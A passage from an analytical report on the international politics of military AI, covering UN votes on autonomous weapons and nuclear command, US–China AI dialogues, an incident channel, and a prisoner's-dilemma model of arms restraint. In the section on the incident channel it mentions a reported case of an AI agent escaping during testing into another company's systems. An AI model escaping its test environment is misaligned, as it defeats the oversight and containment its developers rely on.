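In 2025 China voted for Resolution 80/58, on talks about military AI, and abstained the same day on Resolution 80/57, on autonomous weapons. The most likely reason is that the first gave the UN a larger role, which China has long favoured, and required nothing of the People's Liberation Army, while the second pressed for negotiations on weapons, for which China says conditions are not yet ripe.

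China's vote on the stronger 2026 text would show whether that caution has eased. Løvold lists the five states that opposed it as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, so China may have abstained again or joined the majority. A yes vote would have been consistent with the support for a new protocol that China expressed in Geneva three weeks later.

India and Israel moved in opposite directions. India opposed the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but did not oppose or abstain on the third. Israel abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2025 and 2026, alongside the United States. India's change suggests that a sceptical government with a large army can come to tolerate the Assembly's work, at least while it has no legal force.

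Not every UN text on AI wins a majority this large. On 25 November 2026, another Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The resolutions on military AI have won more support largely because both European and developing countries vote for them.

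### AI and nuclear weapons

In 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the sensors, computers and radio links through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to their nuclear forces. Resolution 80/23 "demands" that people keep control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the text.

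The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. It received nearly 50 fewer votes in favour than either of the other AI resolutions that day. No nuclear-armed state supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan voted neither for nor against. Some allies that rely on American nuclear protection abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* calls this a sign of "grave danger".

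The votes are less alarming as evidence of what these governments plan to do. Britain, France and the United States had all endorsed the passage on human control over nuclear decisions in the REAIM document from Seoul a year earlier. The American vote might reflect the change of administration, but Britain and France did not change governments between the two texts. More probably they objected to the form. The Seoul passage was voluntary, and nuclear-armed states had helped to draft it. In New York, countries without nuclear weapons were making a demand of those that have them, and tied it to disarmament.

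China, by contrast, had declined to endorse the Seoul document, mainly because of that passage, yet it abstained on Mexico's stricter text rather than voting against it. A government's vote on 80/23 is therefore a poor guide to whether it would let a machine launch a nuclear weapon. The resolution shows that non-nuclear states can bring the question to a recorded vote, but they have no way to inspect command systems for compliance.

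### The Security Council

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can impose legal duties on every UN member. A binding decision needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. The United States, China and Russia are permanent members, so each can block such a decision, as it can in the CCW.

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, chaired by Britain. Guterres pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Russia's delegate questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI. The United States chaired another meeting in December 2024. In September 2025, South Korea held an open debate, in which states outside the Council can also speak. South Korea recalled the debate in the First Committee that November, when the military AI resolution came up, according to a United Nations transcript. The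 Council returned to AI in September 2026.

The 2025 debate foreshadowed how the United States would vote that autumn. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to bring AI under central control. American diplomats repeated his argument in the First Committee a few weeks later. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that AI must stay under human control and that states should prevent weapons that operate without human intervention. China defines such weapons narrowly, so his statement was less of a concession to the majority's view than it sounds.

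Speakers in these debates are often ministers or heads of government, who outrank the diplomats at the CCW. The meetings have raised the subject's political profile but have not produced binding rules. They are unlikely to do so as long as the United States rejects international governance of AI and Russia wants each state to judge its own weapons.

### What a large majority can and cannot do

A majority in the Assembly can decide what the UN discusses and fund the work. Each step from 2023 to 2026 depended on such decisions. An agenda item allowed a debate, a report collected positions, some of which governments had not published before, and a meeting let states outside the CCW present their views.

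The Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as it did in 1994 on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is legal. A similar request could test the American and Russian claim that existing law covers autonomous weapons. The opinion would carry legal weight but would not bind any state. The court could also find that existing law permits most such weapons, which might disappoint the states that requested the opinion.

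Repeated resolutions can contribute to customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow a practice and believe the law requires it. But the International Court of Justice found in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a long series of Assembly resolutions against them had not created a ban, partly because many states had voted against or abstained. The resolutions on autonomous weapons have far fewer opponents, but they mostly request reports and negotiations on new rules, which is weak evidence that such rules already exist.

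By majority vote, the Assembly can even open treaty negotiations without a consensus rule. It did this for nuclear weapons in 2016, against the wishes of most nuclear-armed states, and the talks produced a treaty banning the weapons the next year. The United Nations reported that 74 states had joined the treaty by October 2025. None of them had nuclear weapons. A majority can therefore create a treaty that binds the states that join it, but cannot make the countries with the weapons join.

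The General Assembly also cannot instruct the CCW. The two bodies have many of the same members, and most governments that voted for negotiations in New York in October 2026 would presumably have voted for them in Geneva in November, but the CCW did not hold a vote.

### The Secretary-General's deadline

In his July 2023 policy paper, *A New Agenda for Peace*, Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross joined his call that October, and Guterres repeated it in his 2024 report to the Assembly.

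The Secretary-General had no power to enforce the deadline, but it gave campaigners and sympathetic governments a common target. The expert group's mandate happened to end the same year. The deadline was ambitious from the start, because it allowed about three years for a treaty that the CCW had not begun to negotiate after almost a decade of talks.

Guterres had wanted negotiations finished in 2026, but by the time the Review Conference opened, supporters could hope at most to begin them that year. In a video message, he urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The mandate that the parties adopted did not commit them to such an instrument, so his deadline will pass unmet. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so any new deadline will have to come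 from his successor or from the Assembly.

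## What have Washington and Beijing agreed between themselves?

The United States and China have agreed on very little about military AI, and outsiders could check almost none of it. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to the US Treasury secretary, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that people should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. China's state news agency reported the meeting without mentioning military decisions.

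The two governments also restarted an official dialogue on AI in 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue and the channel cover AI risks in general, and it is unclear how much of either concerns military AI.

| Meeting | Promise relevant to AI | Could outsiders check it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Official talks on AI | Yes | One round, six months later |
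| Geneva, May 2024 | None | – | No second round under Biden |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No formal AI talks until 2026 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Yes | Talks in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Another exchange by November; an incident channel | Yes, at least whether they exist | Unclear |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, on the US account | No | Leaders due to meet again in mid-December |

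### Biden and Xi, 2023–2024

When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, their governments announced a new channel for consultation on AI, as Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recounts. The two leaders did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported beforehand that they would.

The channel led to only one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. According to China-US Focus, the two governments made no decisions there and issued no joint statement, though both said they were satisfied to have exchanged views. Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, said the channel would help the two countries find areas to work on together while they competed in others. They had not found any such areas by the time Biden left office.

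The leaders themselves made the nuclear statement when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments reported it. They also said the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but did not explain what that would involve.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though later accounts sometimes make it sound broader. AI Prompt Packs' *US and China Resume AI Talks Amid Breakthrough Fears* (2026), for example, describes a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command. The statement does not limit the use of AI to inform leaders in the minutes before they decide. If an AI system misread radar data and reported incoming missiles, a president who believed the report and ordered a launch would still have made the decision personally, which would satisfy the statement.

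Neither country could verify the other's compliance without inspecting its command system, which no nuclear power would allow. The statement probably did not require either country to change its plans, since there is no sign that either intended to let a machine order a launch. It mattered mostly because China made the commitment publicly. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had been pressing China to do the same.

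### The return of official talks under Trump

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, their first meeting of Trump's second term. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presents the outcome as a trade deal covering matters such as fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and semiconductors.

AI returned to the agenda at the Beijing summit in May 2026, largely because of cyberattacks. Officials and companies regarded Anthropic's model Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a press report from the week of the summit. A US official said Washington wanted a channel of communication but had not decided what form it should take.

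On 19 May, after Trump's visit, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The ministry gave no details of the dialogue's scope, the newsletter aisafetychina noted. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. Keeping models away from criminals is an easier subject for two rivals than limiting their own weapons, because both benefit without giving anything up.

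Bessent was also chosen to lead the first round, planned for mid-September. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described it as the first official meeting devoted only to AI since Trump's return. The choice of a finance minister is a further sign that weapons were not the main subject.

#### The incident channel

Bessent focused on creating an incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House fact sheet released after the 24 September summit, quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Yonhap, 2026), names a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

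Beijing did not comment at first. By 26 September both governments had confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The evidence for the channel is therefore stronger than the evidence for the later understanding about military decisions, which only American officials have described as an agreement.

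Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An event like that would presumably justify using the channel. If a software error caused a US naval drone to ram a Chinese patrol boat, it is less clear whether the two sides should use this channel or the military crisis lines. Officers could lose time in an emergency working out whom to call.

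Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The new dialogue had a date for its next exchange, but its subject, "risks and benefits", was very broad.

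The maritime talks are also a warning that a government can stop using a channel just when the other side most needs it. China called off a round in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

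It is unclear whether officials held the exchange that was due by November. Yonhap took the deadline to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month. That meeting took place, but a few minutes on AI during talks about trade and Taiwan would be a poor substitute for a session of specialists.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, while the CCW's Review Conference was under way in Geneva. The published accounts differ on whether the two presidents agreed on anything about military AI.

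Bessent gave the strongest account of the agreement in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He listed this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

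Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about the security risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone, although it reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The only request about AI that it attributes to Trump is for more cooperation on "super intelligence", alongside farm products and energy.

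American delegates in Geneva made a more modest claim than Bessent. They said that week that the presidents had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting. That doesn't show that the presidents agreed on how to meet this need.

The accounts do not contradict one another. Xi could easily have accepted Bessent's sentence, since China has long said that weapons should stay under human control, and Xinhua may have left out the exchange. Bessent had a reason to present a general remark as an achievement. Without a published joint text, neither government can hold the other to a particular wording. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

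#### "Any decision" or "major operation"?

Bessent first described the understanding as being about human involvement in "any" military decision. But he then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

The difference matters a great deal for autonomous weapons. If a general orders an attack on an enemy airfield and sends 200 drones that choose their own targets once they arrive, the operation satisfies the narrower version because a person launched it. The broader version would require someone to be involved each time a drone picked a target, though "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to watching a screen.

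If the presidents meant the narrower version, they ruled out something that neither country is known to want. Either army would have to change almost nothing, since commanders already order major operations.

The understanding did not slow their competition in AI either. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said this rivalry had "nothing to do" with the principle of human involvement. He may be right, because a principle this general is easier to separate from the rivalry than a rule limiting a particular weapon would be.

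Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The action plan mentioned by Xinhua would be an obvious place to record the understanding in wording that both governments publish.

### Unofficial dialogues

Experts from the two countries have been talking for longer, and more regularly, than their governments have. Diplomats call such meetings "Track 2". The participants do not represent their governments, but many used to work for them or still advise them, so they can pass ideas between the meetings and their governments.

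The longest-running dialogue on AI and security began in October 2019, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's CISS. Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, introduced a public event on the dialogue in January 2025, according to the transcript from Brookings (2025). A participant named Edelman later told a Brookings interviewer that the talks rested on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust, and that the political relationship between the two governments had constantly made them harder.

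CISS published a report connected with this work, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, in June 2026, a month after the leaders agreed to restart official talks.

Other groups have covered related ground:

- In May 2024 American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand while officials were holding their only round of talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop (2024), which interviewed participants, described the unofficial meeting as the deeper of the two.
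- In October 2025 a dialogue on the digital economy produced a written consensus with recommendations to both governments and a list of the delegates, published by NCUSCR (2025), the National Committee on US–China Relations. It covers AI and semiconductors but does not deal specifically with military uses.

The experts' clearest contribution was to keep meeting unofficially between May 2024 and 2026, when the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks. Their effect on policy is much harder to show. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for five years when Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement, and it may have helped prepare for the statement, but the leaders could have agreed on such a general sentence without it.

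Unofficial experts can also criticise their own side publicly, which Chinese diplomats rarely do. The CISS commentary notes that China has not set out a clear public agenda for the official dialogue, which leaves the United States to propose most of the topics.

### Do bilateral talks make up for the weakness of larger forums?

In the autumn of 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the REAIM document from Seoul, mainly because of its passage on nuclear weapons. China apparently found it easier to make this commitment to its main rival, as an equal, than to sign a text that other governments had drafted.

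The Seoul commitment was broader than the Lima one, however. It covered all actions that "inform" a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out, so it would have applied to the radar software in the earlier example. The narrower wording in Lima helped China agree there after it had turned down the Seoul passage, and the smaller setting may have helped too.

The bilateral record on autonomous weapons is far from a substitute for the CCW. Despite its deletions, the expert group's September 2026 report describes the weapons it covers and suggests limits on their use, while Trump and Xi have published neither a description nor limits. Their understanding also does not seem to have helped in Geneva. Two governments that had agreed on a sentence about human control could have proposed it for the CCW's new mandate, but Løvold's detailed account of the drafts mentions no joint American and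 Chinese proposal.

Unlike the larger forums, the incident channel could help during a crisis. If an AI system malfunctioned near Taiwan, a quick explanation from one government to the other might prevent retaliation, whereas a meeting of 128 states in Geneva would come months too late. The channel can help only if the line works and people are willing to answer it.

### Do they draw attention away from Geneva and New York?

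The order of events suggests that American diplomats were not neglecting the larger forums in favour of a bilateral process with Beijing. When the United States turned against the General Assembly's resolutions in the autumn of 2025 and the REAIM document in February 2026, the two governments had held no formal AI talks for well over a year. In 2024, when they were talking, the United States still supported the work of both forums.

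Competition for officials' time is not a convincing explanation either, because Bessent leads the dialogue from the Treasury, while the State Department and the Pentagon handle the CCW.

A more plausible worry is that the United States could use bilateral talks to argue against anything stronger. Its delegates told the CCW about the presidents' conversation while still resisting a binding treaty. On the day he met Xi, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His administration evidently prefers direct dealings with Beijing to a global process.

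But the argument does not appear to have persuaded anyone in Geneva. Most states there kept asking for a treaty mandate, and the United States had made its counterproposal two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting. China has taken part in both kinds of talks, and said it supported a new CCW protocol in the same week that Xi met Trump.

### Russia and everyone else

Russia has no part in the AI dialogue, the incident channel or the Lima statement. Russia and the United States hold nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, so a promise about nuclear decisions that leaves Russia out covers only part of the danger. Even a detailed agreement between Washington and Beijing on autonomous weapons would not have saved the mandate in Geneva, because Russia could still have objected.

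Washington and Beijing can include Russia in their talks when they want to. On 19 November, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin for more than an hour. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) said the meeting could be a turning point in history or "a quickly forgotten photo op". It named nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine as the subjects, but not AI.

Other countries have to rely on what the two governments publish. Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan could be drawn into a clash that began with a malfunctioning American or Chinese drone, yet none of them takes part in the dialogue, and neither government has publicly assured them that it would use the incident channel to warn them.

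## How much of the deadlock does great-power rivalry explain?

Rivalry is the main reason the United States, China and Russia have accepted no limits on their autonomous weapons. It explains less of the failure in the forums, which mostly came earlier, when governments refused to open negotiations or endorse voluntary texts. The CCW's consensus rule, the use of AI in current wars and a wider American turn against UN agreements explain much of that failure.

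### The prisoner's dilemma

The Dutch defence minister's remark at A Coruña about a "prisoner's dilemma" sums up the rivalry explanation. In this problem from game theory, two players would both be better off if both held back than if neither did, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the other does. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes the same worry, that a "less conscientious enemy" could exploit any limits an army accepts.

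Suppose two rival powers, A and B, each decide every year whether to arm themselves with autonomous weapons or refrain. The payoffs here are assumed, and higher numbers are better.

| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A arms** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If government B refrains from arming, government A gets 4 by arming and 3 by refraining. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by refraining. A therefore does better by arming whatever it expects B to do, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2, when they could have had 3 if both had refrained. Neither government has to be aggressive for this to happen.

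#### When the rivals meet again

Governments face each other year after year, so each can threaten to end its restraint if the other cheats. For example, each could refrain from arming until it catches the other doing so, and then arm permanently.

Whether the threat works depends on how much the governments care about the future. Let δ (delta), between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives the next round relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff in the next round is worth nine-tenths of the same payoff now. A government that expects a war soon would have a lower δ.

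A government that always refrains gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1−δ) in total. One that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every round after that, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1−δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ (4−3)/(4−2) = 0.5.

This assumes that the victim notices at once. If the cheating goes unnoticed for three rounds, the cheater gets 4 in each of them before the payoff falls to 2. The condition then becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.79.

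If two governments each have a discount factor (δ) of 0.6, lasting restraint is worth 7.5 to each of them. Cheating is worth 7.0 if the other side detects it after one round, so they keep the agreement. If detection takes three rounds, cheating is worth 8.9 and the agreement breaks down, even though the governments' preferences have not changed. If cheating could stay hidden for ten rounds, δ would have to be at least about 0.93 for the agreement to hold.

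However much two governments value the future, both will arm if each expects the other to. They need some way to agree on restraint and convince each other that they mean it, which is one reason to hold talks.

### Why AI in weapons is hard to verify

Cheating can realistically go unnoticed for a long time even with missiles, which are large and need visible tests. American officials said that in the late 2000s Russia began testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces. The United States accused Russia publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge throughout.

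Military AI is much easier to hide than nuclear missiles. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and under past treaties American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles. But a drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack and one that doesn't can be the same machine with different software. An inspector who looked at the drone would learn little, and its owner could change the software after the inspector left.

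Few armies would let inspectors examine the software itself, because that would show a rival how the drone recognises its targets, and so how to fool it. Even full access might not be enough, because engineers usually cannot tell what a neural network will do in every situation by reading its code. Inspectors would have to run long tests on a version that the army might replace the following week. They would learn little from purchases either, because many of the chips and cameras have civilian uses.

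An inspector would also need to know which weapons the rule covers. At the 2025 sessions of the CCW's expert group, India, Japan and Singapore wanted the rule to cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target. Most other states, including Britain and New Zealand, thought that selecting a target includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues attribute seemingly technical disputes like this one to the states' interest in a broad or narrow rule.

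The use of autonomous weapons in battle is easier to detect than their possession. Investigators can recover the software from a crashed drone. If a drone hit its target after jamming cut its radio link, it may have chosen the target itself, but a pilot may also have picked the target before losing contact. A ban on certain uses would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on development, though still much harder to verify than a limit on missiles.

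Governments could make checking easier by requiring weapons to keep records of how they reach a decision. But IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch found the expert group's final text of September 2026 had dropped its references to explainability and traceability, which help investigators reconstruct a targeting decision. The text had also dropped references to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States for weakening it, though some of this language was already missing from a January draft.

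A government that wanted mutual restraint and feared only that its rival would cheat would probably have fought to keep these words, so the deletions are some of the best evidence against explaining the deadlock as a simple prisoner's dilemma.

States can ban a weapon without verification. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, has no inspection system. But armies had much less use for blinding lasers than they now have for drones that work without a radio link.

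### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that both powers prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. A government that expects to win an arms race may prefer mutual arming. If mutual arming is worth 3 to it and mutual restraint only 2, there is no dilemma, and no value of δ makes restraint worthwhile. Game theorists call this game "deadlock". Better inspections would not help, because the government would not want the agreement even if everyone kept it.

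President Trump has spoken of a "race" for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". The Arms Control Association links that goal to the American votes against UN texts in 2025. If he means it literally, the United States is closer to what game theorists call deadlock, in which a player prefers mutual competition to mutual restraint, than to a prisoner's dilemma. China is behind in some of the technology and has more to gain from mutual restraint, but its proposed ban is too narrow to achieve much of it.

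The payoffs are also the same for both players, whereas a treaty might restrain one country more than the other. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, argues that rules on AI, especially those China proposes, would disadvantage the United States disproportionately. Its evidence is that China has taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. The argument has some merit, because American courts, journalists and members of Congress can expose a breach by their own government in ways that their Chinese counterparts cannot. But trade is an imperfect comparison. A country that finds its rival cheating on an arms agreement can start arming again, which limits how long the rival benefits.

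The difficulty of detecting cheating does not explain why a government would refuse to sign a treaty, because a government that planned to cheat would want to sign so that its rivals would disarm. Refusing makes more sense for a government that expects its own lawyers, officers or voters to hold it to the rules. The United States may be such a government, but this explanation is less convincing for Russia.

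The model also has only two players, but the United States and China might trust each other and still arm because of Russia. In the model, every limit is a sacrifice, although some of the measures governments discussed, such as testing software before using it, would make an army more effective.

Most of the decisions in the forums did not require restraint from any country. The payoffs apply when one country gives up a weapon and its rival does not. A country gives up no weapons by attending a three-day meeting, so the fear of unilateral restraint can't by itself explain a vote against holding the meeting.

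### Where rivalry does not fit the record

#### Washington and Moscow on the same side

The United States and Russia back opposing sides in much of the world, yet they worked for the same changes in Geneva. On the last day of the September session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that India and Turkey also supported the American preference for guidelines over a treaty. The United States had formally asked at least six countries for their support, which one diplomat took as a sign that the Americans wanted a consensus.

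This group's membership does not follow the usual rivalries. Turkey belongs to NATO, and India competes with China. Pakistan, India's main rival, was among the 42 states that declared the draft ready for negotiation in 2025. All three great powers and Israel also insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons, according to Bruun and colleagues. Most other states wanted to delete it, partly because it might create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property.

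Rivalry could plausibly still explain why the United States and Russia both want few limits, since the United States is arming against China, and Russia against Ukraine and NATO. But on this account, the two countries are protecting their freedom to arm from limits that most states want, and their rivalry with each other did not prevent them from cooperating.

The East Asia Institute in Seoul, which Tan cites, attributes the joint US-Russian position to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI and Russia's distrust of Western-led norms. It adds that both countries are nuclear powers with permanent seats on the Security Council. The attitudes it describes match what the two governments say. The countries' shared status explains less, since France has the same status but asked for treaty negotiations.

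#### China's votes

Fear of a rival is not enough by itself to make a government reject talks. In 2025, China voted with the majority for the UN's talks on military AI, while the United States voted against them. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that both powers are abandoning efforts to restrain military AI. This is consistent with the A Coruña summit, where neither endorsed the document, but not with China's vote at the UN.

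China gave up nothing by voting as it did, so its vote is poor evidence that it would accept limits. But the meeting would not have required the United States to give up anything either. The two rivals faced the same low-risk choice and decided differently, so something besides the rivalry must have influenced at least one of them.

#### A deadlock older than the present tensions

The CCW had already failed to open treaty negotiations in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Worsening relations after the invasion therefore did not derail talks that had been going well. Earlier rivalry could still have contributed to the failure, since Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and the United States and China had been in a trade war since 2018.

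Rivalry and deadlock match even less closely over the CCW's longer history. Governments adopted the convention in October 1980, when the great powers were bitterly divided and less than ten months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. In 2011 the United States pushed for a CCW protocol on cluster munitions with support from Russia and China, but about 50 states blocked it because it was weaker than the ban that many of them had already joined.

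### What else could explain the failures?

#### The consensus rule

The consensus rule is the most direct cause of the result in Geneva. Most governments wanted negotiations, so a majority vote would almost certainly have opened them. Løvold calls the conference a "masterclass" in how consensus turns broad support into a weak result.

REAIM has no consensus rule, yet the United States and China declined to endorse its 2026 document. Dropping the CCW's rule would therefore have allowed other states to negotiate, but it would not have made the great powers more willing to accept the result.

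The rule is also partly related to rivalry, because states with large armies value their protection from being outvoted more when they distrust the other members. But it gives the same protection to governments such as Turkey, whose reasons for objecting are quite different.

#### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Armies are less likely to accept limits on a tool they are using in a war. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin in early September that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The timing fits the war with Iran, which began at the end of February, but it fits equally well with Trump's order in June for the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons.

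The content of the deletions is better evidence than their timing. The deleted requirement that people check targets identified by AI could have slowed the American strikes on the first day of the war with Iran, because carefully reviewing every target would have taken many officers or a lot of time.

Fighting a war with AI does not always turn a government against a treaty. Ukraine relies on drones at least as heavily as Russia does, and Bot Mutiny groups it with the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Ukraine may expect a protocol to hinder Russia more than itself, or may want to stay close to its European supporters. Russia and the United States also opposed a treaty before these wars began. The wars probably gave them more to lose from certain limits and strengthened their opposition.

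#### A wider American retreat from UN texts

Horowitz and Kahn discuss the future of REAIM in light of "Washington's changing approach to the world". If the United States is turning against international texts in general, we would expect it to also oppose texts unrelated to AI or to China's military power. Two votes in the autumn of 2026 help to test this, but they give conflicting evidence.

On 29 October, the United States cast the only vote against a previously uncontested resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which Japan, Colombia and South Africa had proposed. According to 日本時事新聞, the UN's meeting record (GA/DIS/3781) includes no reason for the American vote.

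The United States opposed six resolutions on conventional weapons that day.

| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | Voting against |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal trade in small arms | 178–1–0 | United States |
| Improvised explosive devices | 176–1–2 | United States |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 151–1–25 | United States |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 138–1–38 | United States |
| Ban on anti-personnel mines | 158–2–20 | United States, Russia |
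| Autonomous weapons | 163–5–9 | United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel, North Korea |

Fear of losing an AI race cannot explain a US vote against a text on roadside bombs. American gun politics might explain the votes on small arms and the Arms Trade Treaty, which Trump had rejected in 2019, but not all the votes on the list. The retreat is only partial, however. On the same day, the committee passed without a vote a related resolution on helping countries curb the illegal arms trade, so the United States did not object to it.

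The pattern goes back at least to 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will, the United States requested a vote that autumn on a text about environmental norms in disarmament agreements, which the First Committee passed by 170 votes to one. In December it was one of three countries to oppose a resolution on openness about activities in space, according to the United Nations. It has also opposed many texts outside disarmament. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that the United States voted against several of those drafts. In the next group of texts, it opposed one on sand and dust storms because the text mentioned meetings in Tehran.

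The 79–57 vote in late November on the UN's role in non-military AI is weaker evidence, though it looks similar at first. EconoTimes takes the result from a press release of the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed it. Japan, Norway and Switzerland also voted against, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand raised mainly procedural objections.

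The vote does not show an American retreat, since 57 countries opposed the draft. It is better evidence about Russia, which introduced the draft to have the General Assembly affirm the UN's role in civilian AI. Russia wants to keep talks on autonomous weapons out of the Assembly, but its request on civilian AI makes a general dislike of UN discussions about AI an unlikely reason.

Judging by the small-arms vote and others like it, a wider American retreat best explains why the United States changed its votes on military AI between 2024 and 2025. It probably also explains much of the American refusal at A Coruña. Rivalry may have contributed, and Bruun and colleagues name both the new administration and greater geopolitical tension as likely reasons for the 2025 votes. But the retreat cannot explain why the United States resisted a treaty under earlier presidents, or anything Russia and China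 did.

#### UN budget cuts

The UN is short of money, partly because the United States, its largest contributor, has paid late or not in full. Governments are under pressure to give it fewer new tasks. In March 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on how it creates and reviews mandates, with the aim of "an efficient and effective United Nations". The vote was 168 to four, according to a table from Switzerland's foreign ministry (Swiss FDFA, 2026).

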